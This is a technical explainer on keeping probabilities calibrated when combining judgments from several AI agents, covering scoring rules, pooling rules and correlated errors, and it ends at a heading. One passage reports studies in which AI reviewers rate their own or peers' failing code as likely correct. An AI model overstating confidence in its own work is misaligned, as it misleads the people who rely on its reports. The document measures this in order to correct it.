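# Preserving calibrated uncertainty when combining judgments from multiple AI agents

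## What calibration means and where a group of AI agents can lose it

Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. The idea also applies to a person, a betting market or an AI system. It matters most to people who act on the forecasts. If events given a 70% chance happen only 40% of the time, any decision that relies on the 70% figure suffers.

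Developers now often give several AI agents the same question and merge their judgments. An agent here is one run of a language model with its own prompt, tools and evidence, and a panel is the group of agents whose judgments are merged. Panels can do very well. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the institute's benchmark of questions about future events. The top system, from Cassi AI, uses an ensemble of models. But a merged probability may not be calibrated, even if every agent's own probability was.

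### Four agents and twenty events

Suppose four agents forecast the same twenty events. Eight of the first ten happen, and two of the last ten do. Each agent assigns one probability to each of the first ten events and another to each of the last ten.

| Agent | First ten events (8 happen) | Other ten events (2 happen) | Brier score | Log loss | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 80% | 20% | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.80 |
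| 95/5 | 95% | 5% | 0.183 | 0.640 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| 60/40 | 60% | 40% | 0.200 | 0.592 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.50 |

The 80/20 agent is calibrated. The 95/5 agent is overconfident because its probabilities are closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies are. The 60/40 agent is underconfident because its probabilities are too close to the base rate, the overall share of events that happen (here 50%).

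The 50/50 agent is also calibrated, but it is useless. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about any forecaster who always states the base rate. The 50/50 agent lacks discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half. Perfect sorting gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. Three of the agents all score 0.80 because they sort the events identically and differ only in the probabilities they assign. A developer who has past outcomes can correct those probabilities by relabelling 95% as 80%, but relabelling can't separate events that all received 50%.

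### The scores

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

An 80% forecast scores 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it does not, and lower scores are better. The 80/20 agent therefore averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. An agent that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

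Log loss is the mean of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log loss = −(1/N) Σ ln(probability of the actual outcome)

The 80/20 agent's average log loss is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.50. Log loss has no upper limit, so a 99.9% forecast that turns out wrong scores 6.9, whereas the Brier score for a single forecast never exceeds 1. This is why the 95/5 agent in the table does better than the 60/40 agent on the Brier score but worse on log loss. Which agent is worse depends on how heavily the user wants to penalize rare, very confident misses.

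Expected calibration error, or ECE, looks at calibration alone. It groups forecasts into bins of similar probability and averages the gaps between forecast and frequency, weighted by bin size:

ECE = Σ (share of forecasts in the bin) × |mean forecast in the bin − observed frequency in the bin|

The 95/5 agent's forecasts fall into two bins of ten, each 15 points off, so its ECE is 0.15. ECE changes with the choice of bins and the sample size, and the useless 50/50 agent gets a perfect zero, so ECE should never be the only measure used.

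Log odds are another way to write a probability p, as ln(p/(1−p)). An 80% probability becomes ln 4, or about 1.39, while 50% becomes 0 and 20% becomes −1.39. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Starting from 50%, adding one piece of evidence worth 1.39 gives 80%, and adding two gives 2.77, or 94%. The scale also stretches the extremes, so the step from 95% to 99% is longer than the step from 50% to 80%.

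The Brier score and log loss are both strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability that they actually hold. For the Brier score the proof takes a line. If an agent's best estimate is q and it reports p, its expected score is

q(1−p)² + (1−q)p² = (p−q)² + q(1−q)

The last term does not depend on the report, and (p−q)² is zero only when p equals q, so an honest report gets the best (lowest) expected score. If an agent's best estimate is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and reporting 90% gives 0.25. Absolute error lacks this property. With the same best estimate, reporting 70% gives an expected error of 0.42, and reporting 100% gives only 0.30, so a developer who tuned agents on absolute error would train them to exaggerate.

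A 1973 decomposition expresses the Brier score as reliability (the squared calibration gap, so lower is better) minus resolution (how far the groups' frequencies differ from the base rate) plus uncertainty (how balanced the outcomes are). *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) applies it to language models. For the 95/5 agent, the score is 0.0225 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.1825. If a panel's Brier score worsens after a discussion, its builder can use the decomposition to see whether the agents became less calibrated or got worse at telling cases apart.

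### Getting a probability out of a language model

Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, sort the methods into three families.

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. The prompt that the forecasting platform Metaculus gives its own bots ends with a request for a probability between 0 and 100. This works with any model, but the number is generated text, and nobody knows how well it matches real frequencies until they check it against outcomes.

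As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For a yes-or-no question, a developer can read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and rescale them to sum to one. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, get numbers this way from the small model that revises their forecasts. For longer answers, Elahi and colleagues average the log probabilities over all the tokens, so that length alone does not make an answer look doubtful. Some providers do not offer access to token probabilities. The probabilities also depend on exact wording, while users care about meaning. Lin and colleagues point out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but split the probability between them.

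The remaining family of methods estimates confidence from agreement. The developer asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness, and if seven samples give the same answer, the confidence is 70%. For a panel of agents, the equivalent measure is the vote share, which is unreliable when the agents share errors. For event forecasts, the share of runs that favor "yes" is not the probability of the event. If ten runs each give "yes" a 60% chance, they all favor "yes", but it would be wrong to report 100%.

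### Forecasting an event and trusting an answer

An event forecast gives the probability of a claim set by the question, such as that a company will file for a stock listing by March. Every agent rates the same claim, and an answer of 30% is as meaningful as one of 80%. The evidence often justifies nothing more extreme than 60%.

An agent's confidence in an answer is its rating of how likely the answer it just gave is to be correct, on a question that already has a solution. Two agents with different answers are rating different claims, and an agent that changes its answer during a discussion is then rating a new claim. When there are only two options, confidence in the chosen one should not fall below 50%.

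Confusing a model's confidence in its own answer with its probability of "yes" spoils the data. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) gave five models 300 yes-or-no event questions from the prediction market Kalshi and asked each for an answer, followed by its confidence that the answer was "yes". Sixty percent of the questions resolved "no", yet GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 only once. It was probably rating its confidence in its own answer, whether that was "yes" or "no". Scoring its numbers as probabilities of "yes" gives an ECE of 0.395, which likely makes the model look much worse calibrated than it is.

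### Which way agents err

Several teams report that language models hedge toward 50% when forecasting events. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater and say that language models often state something like 60% where 85% would be right. When they moved the system's probabilities away from 50% by a fixed amount, its Brier score on a set of ForecastBench questions fell from 0.1140 to 0.1076, as one would expect if the forecasts had been underconfident. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four agents with web search forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. Every agent's top picks won more often than its stated probabilities implied, with ECE between 0.068 and 0.116. But favourites did unusually well that summer, and the betting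 market looked underconfident too, so the result is weak evidence about the agents.

Staying near the base rate is also sometimes correct, because a model that knows little about a question ought to hedge. Li and colleagues gave four Claude models about 1,500 market questions each (fewer for one model), without search or background information. The models converged on "the same hedged predictions" and had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, better than the score of about 0.216 from always stating the base rate.

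Some evidence suggests that models don't always hedge. In Nel's study, one comparison is unaffected by the confusion over "yes". Average confidence ranged from 74% to 82%, while accuracy ranged from 64% to 69%. The gap was under 5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 for Qwen3-235B. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) reports that models were typically overconfident about events they rated likely. When the prompt asked for the forecast as a story, however, two Claude Sonnet models gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Yuan and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Bridgewater system, found that a similar adjustment, pushing forecasts away from 50%, made a GPT-5.1 forecaster's Brier score 1.68% worse on questions from mid-2026. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) found no clear overall gain from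 recalibrating Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hedging is common, but it can vary with the model, the prompt and the access to search, so builders have to measure it for their own panel.

Agents err in the opposite direction, toward overconfidence, when they judge their own answers and work, and by much more. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks. A fresh agent running the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it was right. The GPT-5.2 Codex reviewers gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of the solutions worked. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 they were 61% and 27%. The estimates also distinguished poorly between correct and incorrect solutions, with AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58.

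Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling. On the 87 that survived an audit, it gave itself a 61.7% chance on average, but it settled only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. Its estimates still ranked the conjectures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled three of the eight it rated in the eighties and only two of the 42 it rated in the fifties. The estimates were therefore useful for deciding where to spend effort, even though they were poor as probabilities. The model kept only problems it rated at 50% or more, so the study can't show whether its lower estimates are calibrated.

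### How panels are arranged

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most research on uncertainty in language models still concerns single-turn question answering. Working systems now go beyond this, and most follow one of a few designs.

The simplest way to combine agents' judgments is to have them work independently and then take a vote, mean or median of their results. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus used the median forecast of leading bots on yes-or-no questions. Across 99 questions of all types, the difference between the bot team's score and that of a team of ten professional forecasters was not statistically significant. Combining forecasts is now normal practice. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports that 86% of the prize winners in the fall 2025 tournament did so.

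Other panels discuss in rounds. In the two-agent version that Elahi and colleagues study, each agent first gives an answer, its reasoning and a confidence, then reads the other's reasoning and answers again. One question thus yields four answers with four confidences, and someone has to decide which of them the system reports.

In a chain, each agent builds on the previous agent's output, as when one agent writes a program and another reviews it. With an orchestrator, a lead agent assigns parts of the job to subagents and writes the result from what they return. Real systems mix these designs. In Alur and colleagues' system, several agents research the same question independently. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements among them, runs its own searches to settle them, and proposes a new forecast. This forecast replaces the simple average of the agents' forecasts only if the supervisor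 has high confidence in the change. The system then applies a statistical correction.

### Four places where calibration can go missing

Such a system can be miscalibrated even when every part of it is calibrated. Lin and colleagues give the example of a task with two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. An agent that puts 50% on each step is perfectly calibrated on both, and multiplying those probabilities gives 25% for the whole task. But if both steps succeed only when the same coin lands heads, the true chance is 50%, and if one step succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails, it is zero.

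A panel of agents can lose calibration as early as the first round, when each agent states a probability before seeing anything from the others. Every error that the previous studies found in single models enters the panel at this point.

A group can next lose calibration during the exchange, when agents read one another's work and may revise their judgments. Kaddour and colleagues describe a case from a chain of agents. An agent that had seen only the task description and the existing code gave a 45% chance of success and named the main risk. A reviewer that saw the finished patch put the chance at 82% because the code looked plausible, but the patch failed.

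Pooling the agents' judgments can change the probability even if no agent changes its mind. If five agents each give a 70% probability of "yes" to a yes-or-no question, their average is 70%. Adding up their log odds, as though each agent held separate evidence and had started from 50%, gives 98.6%. The vote share for "yes" is 100%. The figure the user gets depends on the formula, and at most one of the three can match how often the answer to such questions turns out to be "yes".

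The last place a group can lose calibration is in writing the final text. A pooled probability of 70% may reach the reader as "will probably", as "will", or as a paragraph with no number. Another agent that reads the text inherits the uncertainty behind the claim, often without knowing where the claim came from, as Lin and colleagues note.

A builder who stores only the final answer cannot tell which of these stages made calibration worse. To find out, the builder can log each agent's first-round probability, its revised probability, the pooled probability, and the probability a reader would take from the final text, then score all of them against the same outcomes.

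## Choosing a rule for pooling the probabilities

Once several agents have judged the same claim, the builder needs a single probability. In principle, the builder could use Bayes' theorem, starting from the probability before anyone looked into the question and updating on everything the agents found. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) uses medical tests to explain why this rarely works in practice. Suppose a patient takes five tests for a disease and some come back positive. The calculation is easy if the tests err independently. But if a false positive on one test makes a false positive on another more likely, treating the tests as independent moves the probability too far. To account for this, the patient would need data on how the errors are correlated, and may not have any.

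A builder with five agents is usually in the same position. Pooling rules avoid the problem because they need only the stated probabilities and perhaps a weight for each agent.

Before pooling, a builder must pick one candidate answer and find the probability each agent gives it. Suppose two agents choose answer A with confidence 0.90 and 0.70, and a third chooses B with confidence 0.60. If A and B are the only options, the third agent gives A a probability of 0.40, so the builder pools 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40. If there are more options, they may share the remaining 0.40 with A, so the builder has to ask the third agent how likely A is.

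### The rules, applied to one panel

Three agents forecast an event and give it probabilities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60.

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean, with weights that sum to 1:

p = Σ wᵢpᵢ

With equal weights it gives 0.733. The logarithmic pool averages the log odds instead:

ln(p/(1−p)) = Σ wᵢ ln(pᵢ/(1−pᵢ))

The three agents' log odds are 2.197, 0.847 and 0.405. Their mean is 1.150, which converts back to a probability of 0.760. This is higher than the linear pool's result because the log-odds scale widens differences between probabilities near 0 or 1, which gives the 0.90 more influence on the mean. The median is the middle value, 0.70. With an even number of agents, it is the average of the two middle values.

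A builder with a record of resolved questions can also learn the weights. If the first agent has the best record, the weights might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which give 0.780 in the linear pool and 0.808 in the logarithmic pool. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the weights sum to 1, so the pool rescales the forecasts as it combines them. For example, weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.62 in the linear pool, which is lower than two of the three forecasts.

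Now a fourth agent joins and gives the event a probability of 0.001. In the rows with learned weights, this agent gets 5% of the weight and the others share the rest in the same proportions as before.

| Rule | Three agents | With a fourth agent at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.733 | 0.550 |
| Median | 0.700 | 0.650 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 0.760 | 0.296 |
| Linear pool, learned weights | 0.780 | 0.741 |
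| Logarithmic pool, learned weights | 0.808 | 0.734 |

If the fourth agent said 0.000001 instead, the linear pool would hardly change and the median would not change at all. The equal-weight logarithmic pool would drop from 0.296 to 0.070, and an answer of exactly 0 would force it to 0 whatever the others said. This sensitivity is appropriate if the fourth agent found the notice that cancels the event, but it would badly distort the result if the agent misread the question. A builder who uses the logarithmic pool can limit the effect of such an error by clipping every forecast to the range from 0.01 to 0.99. With clipping, the pool of the four forecasts is 0.429.

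### The case for each rule

The linear pool satisfies marginalization, meaning that adding the probabilities of outcomes before pooling gives the same result as adding them afterwards. Suppose two agents forecast whether a bill will pass this year, pass next year or fail. One gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so both think the bill is 90% likely to pass. The linear pool gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, which keeps the probability of passing at 0.90. The logarithmic pool over the three outcomes lowers it to 0.85. Pooling the log odds for each outcome separately gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10, which sum to 0.90 instead of 1. Medians can fall much further short of 1. If three agents each give 0.8 to a different one of three candidates and 0.1 to the others, every candidate has a median of 0.1, and the medians sum to 0.3.

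*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) cites a stronger result. With more than two outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that both returns the agents' forecast when they all agree and makes the pooled probability of an event depend only on the probabilities the agents gave that event. But a single yes-or-no question has no outcomes whose probabilities need to be added together, so marginalization gives no reason to prefer one rule to another.

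The logarithmic pool has a different property, external Bayesianity. When new evidence arrives that everyone interprets the same way, updating each agent and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating the pooled probability. Suppose the three agents give 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, and then a news report appears that is ten times as likely if the event will not happen as if it will. The logarithmic pool falls from 0.760 to 0.240 in either order. The linear pool gives 0.216 if the builder pools first and 0.264 if the agents update first. The property requires weights that sum to 1. If they sum to 1.5 and the agents update before pooling, the pool counts the news one and a half times.

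Neyman and Roughgarden also show that choosing a scoring rule amounts to choosing a pooling rule. On a yes-or-no question, consider how much better a forecaster scores if the event happens than if it doesn't. Under the Brier score, a forecast of p earns a penalty of (1−p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, so the difference is

p² − (1−p)² = 2p − 1

Under log loss the difference is the log odds, ln p − ln(1−p). Neyman and Roughgarden's pool is the probability whose difference equals the weighted average of the agents' differences. Averaging 2p − 1 gives the linear pool, and averaging log odds gives the logarithmic pool.

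For the three agents, the linear pool's Brier score is 0.016 better than the average of the agents' own scores whether or not the event occurs: 0.071 against 0.087 if it does, and 0.538 against 0.553 if it doesn't. No other forecast guarantees as large an improvement. The logarithmic pool's forecast of 0.760 would score 0.029 better than the agents' average if the event occurs but 0.024 worse if it doesn't. Under log loss, the logarithmic pool has the largest guaranteed improvement, 0.049 in either case. This is a reason to average probabilities if the user will judge the forecasts by Brier score, and log odds if the user will judge them by log loss.

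The guarantee is only relative to the average agent, which may be much worse than the best one. It also holds for any set of numbers, including random ones, so it isn't evidence that the pooled probability is calibrated.

Matching the pool to the scoring rule also helps with learning weights. If they match and the score is bounded, a simple procedure that adjusts the weights after each outcome will do almost as well per question, over many questions, as the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight.

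### Why an average of calibrated agents is underconfident

In 2010 the statisticians Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting showed that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated unless the forecasts are always identical. The pooled forecast is underconfident.

The proof for two agents is short. Let Y be the outcome (1 or 0), X₁ and X₂ the agents' probabilities, and Z their average. If an agent is calibrated, a share x of the events to which it gives probability x will happen, and it follows that E[XᵢY] = E[Xᵢ²], where E stands for the average over all cases. Averaging this over both agents gives

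E[ZY] = ½E[X₁²] + ½E[X₂²] = E[Z²] + ¼E[(X₁ − X₂)²]

If Z were calibrated, E[ZY] would equal E[Z²]. The extra term is positive whenever the agents sometimes disagree. Since Z is correct on average, events then tend to happen more often than Z implies when Z is high, and less often when Z is low.

Suppose two agents face yes-or-no questions on which both answers start out equally likely. Each agent sees an independent signal that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each gives 0.70 to the answer its signal points to, so each is perfectly calibrated. Out of 100 questions, the agents will on average both be right on 49, both be wrong on 9, and disagree on 42. When they agree, their shared answer is therefore right 49 times out of 58, or 84.5% of the time, but averaging their probabilities still gives 0.70.

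Averaging improves accuracy here, lowering the Brier score from 0.210 for either agent alone to 0.193. But it raises the ECE from zero for each agent to 0.084, and a pool that gave a probability of 0.845 whenever the agents agreed would have a Brier score of 0.181.

The logarithmic pool and the median also give 0.70 in this case, as does any rule that satisfies the axiom requiring the pool to return the agents' forecast when they all agree. Adding the log odds gives 0.845, which is correct here only because the signals are independent. If both agents had read the same article, 0.70 would be correct. How much to correct the pool depends on how much information the agents share, and the next two sections cover both questions.

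The result also assumes calibrated agents. If the two agents are overconfident, each reporting 0.85 but being right only 70% of the time, then when they agree their average is 0.85 and they are right 84.5% of the time. The pool is almost perfectly calibrated even though neither agent is. A builder therefore can't tell from the agents' calibration alone whether the pool will be overconfident or underconfident.

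### Tests on AI forecasters

The tests so far concern forecasts of events, for which language models often give probabilities too close to 50%. The results may be a poor guide to pooling models' confidence in their answers to questions, where they tend to be overconfident.

Peng and colleagues ran the largest comparison. They arranged 70 language-model forecasters from ForecastBench in 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 yes-or-no questions that every member had forecast. In each group they set aside the model with the best Brier score and formed every possible pair of weaker models, 1,121 pairs in all. They fitted each pair's weights on half of the questions and scored the pooled forecasts on the other half.

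| Rule | Matched or beat the group's best model (Brier score) | Matched or beat both of its own members (Brier score) | Matched or beat the group's best model (ECE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, learned weights | 315 (28%) | 1,073 (96%) | 772 (69%) |
| Log-odds, learned weights | 84 (7%) | 1,022 (91%) | 291 (26%) |
| Plain mean | 70 (6%) | 736 (66%) | 271 (24%) |
| Log-odds, equal weights | 52 (5%) | 689 (61%) | 313 (28%) |

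With equal weights, the two kinds of pool perform similarly. Learning the weights improves the Brier scores of both, but it helps the linear pool far more. It improves ECE only for the linear pool. Peng and colleagues split the questions at random, so related questions from the same period could land in both halves. The learned weights would therefore probably do somewhat worse on next month's questions.

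The linear pool's lead of 315 to 84 may come from how it rescales the forecasts as well as how it combines them, since its weights did not have to sum to 1. In nine of the 16 groups, the best linear pair had weights that summed to between 0.66 and 0.80. These nine include all five groups that Peng and colleagues highlight for the largest gains. In one of the five, the weights were 0.45 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.23 for Mistral Large. If both models say 0.90, this pool gives 0.61, and if both say 0.10, it gives 0.07. It lowers every forecast and can never go above 0.68, which helps if the models give "yes" too much probability. The log-odds pool can't make that correction because its weights only stretch or shrink the forecasts around 0.50, so two forecasts of 0.50 stay at 0.50 whatever the weights are.

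The results by topic support the same conclusion. On political questions, learned linear pooling matched or beat the best model in 23 of 103 pairs, and learned log-odds pooling did so in 17. On financial questions, the counts were 235 and 31 of 287. The best individual models in the financial groups had Brier scores between 0.210 and 0.247, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, so even crude rescaling could improve them a lot. In one financial group, the best linear pair gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.54 and its partner a weight of zero, which amounts to cutting a single model's probabilities almost in half. This pair scored 0.201, against 0.247 for the group's best model.

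Peng and colleagues controlled for this by recalibrating each weaker model separately with Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept to the log odds. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the group's best model in 7 of the 16 groups, while at least one pair combined by learned linear pooling did so in 11. The best recalibrated model matched or beat the group's best pair in only 2. Rescaling thus seems to explain a good part of the success, and combining models adds something more. How much each contributes is uncertain, partly because the best pair came from as many as 136 candidates and the best recalibrated model from at most 17. Fitting the same pairs with weights that must sum to 1 would be a more direct test.

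Alur and colleagues did fit weights of that kind, but for pooling their system's forecast with the price on a prediction market. The system, AIA Forecaster, runs ten agents on each question. Each agent chooses its own searches and uses the results to decide what to search next, so runs of the same model can end up with different evidence. On 1,610 forecasts covering 322 markets, the fitted weights were 0.67 for the market and 0.33 for the system. The pool scored 0.106 on questions left out of the fitting, better than the market's 0.111 and the system's 0.126. Adding the weaker forecaster therefore improved on the stronger one with no overall rescaling. On a set of only 76 questions, however, the pool scored 0.079, worse than the system's own 0.075.

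Alur and colleagues found that the choice of average made little difference in the AIA Forecaster. On 498 ForecastBench questions, a single run scored 0.1182 (lower is better). The mean of ten runs scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and a mean that left out the highest and lowest runs 0.1142. Using ten runs improved the score by about 0.004, while the choice of average changed it by no more than 0.0004. The choice mattered more for human forecasts. For members of the public, the median scored 0.1450 and the mean 0.1586, probably because a public survey attracts more wild answers. For superforecasters, the median scored 0.1110 and the mean 0.1123.

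In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested pooling rules on a panel that knew very little. He asked 15 models, without search, to forecast questions from the prediction market Manifold. He trained two aggregators, a logistic regression and a small neural network, on 160 older questions, then tested every rule on 94 questions that resolved after all the models' training data ended. The logistic regression, which adds up weighted forecasts and converts the total to a probability, had a Brier score of 0.241. The neural network scored 0.264, the plain mean 0.313 and the median 0.343. The logarithmic pool did worse than the median.

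Always forecasting 50% would have given a Brier score of 0.25, and only the logistic regression beat that, by very little. The mean's AUROC was 0.498, no better than guessing, so its poor Brier score came from confident probabilities with no knowledge behind them. Averaging log odds gives confident forecasts more weight, which reduces accuracy in a panel like this.

Douven argues that the learned rules work by exploiting differences in the models' errors. As evidence, he reports that the logistic regression gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others' and had an AUROC of 0.633. But part of the gain must come from hedging. A formula that uses only the difference between Gemini Pro's and Claude Haiku 4.5's forecasts always gives a probability between 0.27 and 0.73, yet it scored 0.243, almost as well as the regression. The regression also gave nine of the 15 models negative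 weights, so a higher forecast from any of them lowered the pooled probability. Those weights may not work as well on new questions, because they were fitted to only 160 questions and the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

Pooling can also do worse than relying on one good model. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had language models rank 30 live Kickstarter projects by how much money they would raise. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual results. An ensemble of the top three models reached about 0.69, and larger ensembles also trailed the best model. Only one pair of models did better, at 0.77, and the difference was not statistically significant. The study combined rankings rather than probabilities, so its results concern discrimination, not calibration. Csaszar and colleagues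 also learned which model was best only after the projects closed. When they repeated the exercise with new projects, the correlation between the models' old and new performance rankings was about 0.54, so choosing the best model in advance would have been risky.

### Which rule to start from

Equal weights are the best start when there are no resolved questions, or only a few dozen. The plain mean suits a panel of three or four agents, where the median would discard much of the information. With five or more, the median loses little information and protects against an agent that misreads the question. If the question has several outcomes whose probabilities must sum to 1, the linear pool is the simplest choice. The logarithmic pool makes sense when the agents are known to hedge and the user cares about log loss, provided the builder clips extreme forecasts first.

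About a hundred to a few hundred resolved questions are too few to estimate weights reliably, so it is usually better to keep the weights equal and use the outcomes to fit a single correction to the pooled probability. On Alur and colleagues' 76 questions, the 95% interval for the system's weight ran from 0.42 to 1.00. Even with 322 markets, it ran from 0.12 to 0.47.

Learned weights are worth trying with many hundreds of questions or more, counting questions about the same event as one. A small panel is enough to begin with. In Peng and colleagues' test, some learned linear pool matched or beat the best model in 11 groups when the panel had two models, 12 with three, and 11 with either four or five. The builder should require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, fit any rescaling as a separate step, and test the result against the plain mean on questions that resolved after those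 in the training set. If the learned weights don't beat the plain mean on those questions, the plain mean is the better rule, and it won't need refitting every time a model changes.

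## Allowing for agents that share evidence and errors

Ten agents rarely supply ten separate pieces of evidence. They may all run on the same base model, and even models from different developers are trained on much of the same internet text. They may also share a prompt, or run similar searches and find the same news stories. If one of those stories is wrong, all ten agents will probably make the same error, and averaging their probabilities won't correct it.

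### The effective number of agents

Suppose the errors of n agents each have mean zero and variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n−1) covariances, divided by n²:

Var(average error) = [nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = σ² [1 + (n−1)ρ] / n

The average of m independent agents would have an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of agents:

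m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Ten agents with ρ = 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.56, independent agents. Adding ninety more of the same kind raises this only to 1.66, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, ten agents count as about 3.6, and the limit is 5.

In the classic paper *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that dependent sources are worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, a later paper on human judges, concludes from their analysis that consulting many experts often isn't worth the cost.

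The formula describes only random error. If every agent overestimates the probability of "yes" by ten percentage points, the average will be ten points too high however many agents there are. The factor by which to multiply the pooled log odds is also different from the effective number. It depends on how much evidence the agents share, and the next section covers it.

### Accuracy and spread

Another result applies to any set of probabilities, with no assumption about correlations. If p̄ is the plain mean of the forecasts and y is the outcome, then

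(p̄ − y)² = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − y)² − (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus their spread. This follows from writing each pᵢ − y as (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y), squaring it, and averaging over the members. The cross terms cancel in the sum because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Krogh and Vedelsby published the identity in 1994 in work on neural networks.

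The panel's forecasts of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60 have a spread of 0.016 whatever the outcome, so the linear pool beat its average member by that amount in either case.

Making the agents disagree more does not necessarily make their average more accurate. Douven points out that the three quantities in the identity can't vary independently, so the identity can't show that diversity causes accuracy. If the third agent says 0.10 instead of 0.60 and the event happens, the spread rises from 0.016 to 0.116, but the members' mean squared error rises more, from 0.087 to 0.303. The average's squared error therefore rises from 0.071 to 0.188.

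The useful kind of diversity is weakly correlated errors among agents that are reasonably accurate. How accurate they need to be depends on the correlation. Let a and b be the mean squared errors of two unbiased agents, with a the smaller. Their equal-weight average beats the better agent when

(a + b + 2ρ√(ab)) / 4 < a

With ρ = 0, the weaker agent can have up to three times the better agent's squared error and still improve the average. With ρ = 0.6 the limit is about 1.5 times, and with ρ = 0.9 it is 1.1 times.

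### Which models a team can least afford to lose

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in event forecasts. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, all resolved between May and July 2025. Their five models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained on other forecasting questions. They ran the searches in advance and put the results into fixed prompts, so differences between the forecasts probably came mostly from the models.

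Each model forecast every question three times. Aitchison and colleagues then scored the 101 possible teams made by dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one model. They used Metaculus's baseline score, a rescaled log score that gives 0 points for a forecast of 50% and 100 for assigning 100% to the actual outcome.

The best team had two samples from the fine-tuned model, one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none from Kimi K2.5. The best team without Grok 4 scored about 1.7 points worse, even though Grok 4 ranked only third on its own. The best team without the fine-tuned model scored about 0.6 points worse, and the best teams without GPT-5 or without Gemini 3 Pro each scored less than 0.1 points worse. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, so one could replace another, while Grok 4's forecasts differed more from theirs.

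This is a small study of one tournament. It reports no confidence intervals, and it chose the best team and scored it on the same questions. Even the order of the models may be fragile, although Aitchison and colleagues treat it as robust and the sizes of the gaps as indicative. A gap of 1.7 points over 113 questions is 192 points in total, and on this scale a team gains 200 points by raising its forecast from 5% to 20% on a single event that then happens. The whole result could therefore come from one surprising event to which Grok 4 gave a somewhat higher probability. The study also measured diversity by how much the forecasts differed, so a model with erratic forecasts would look diverse too.

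### Error correlation across model families

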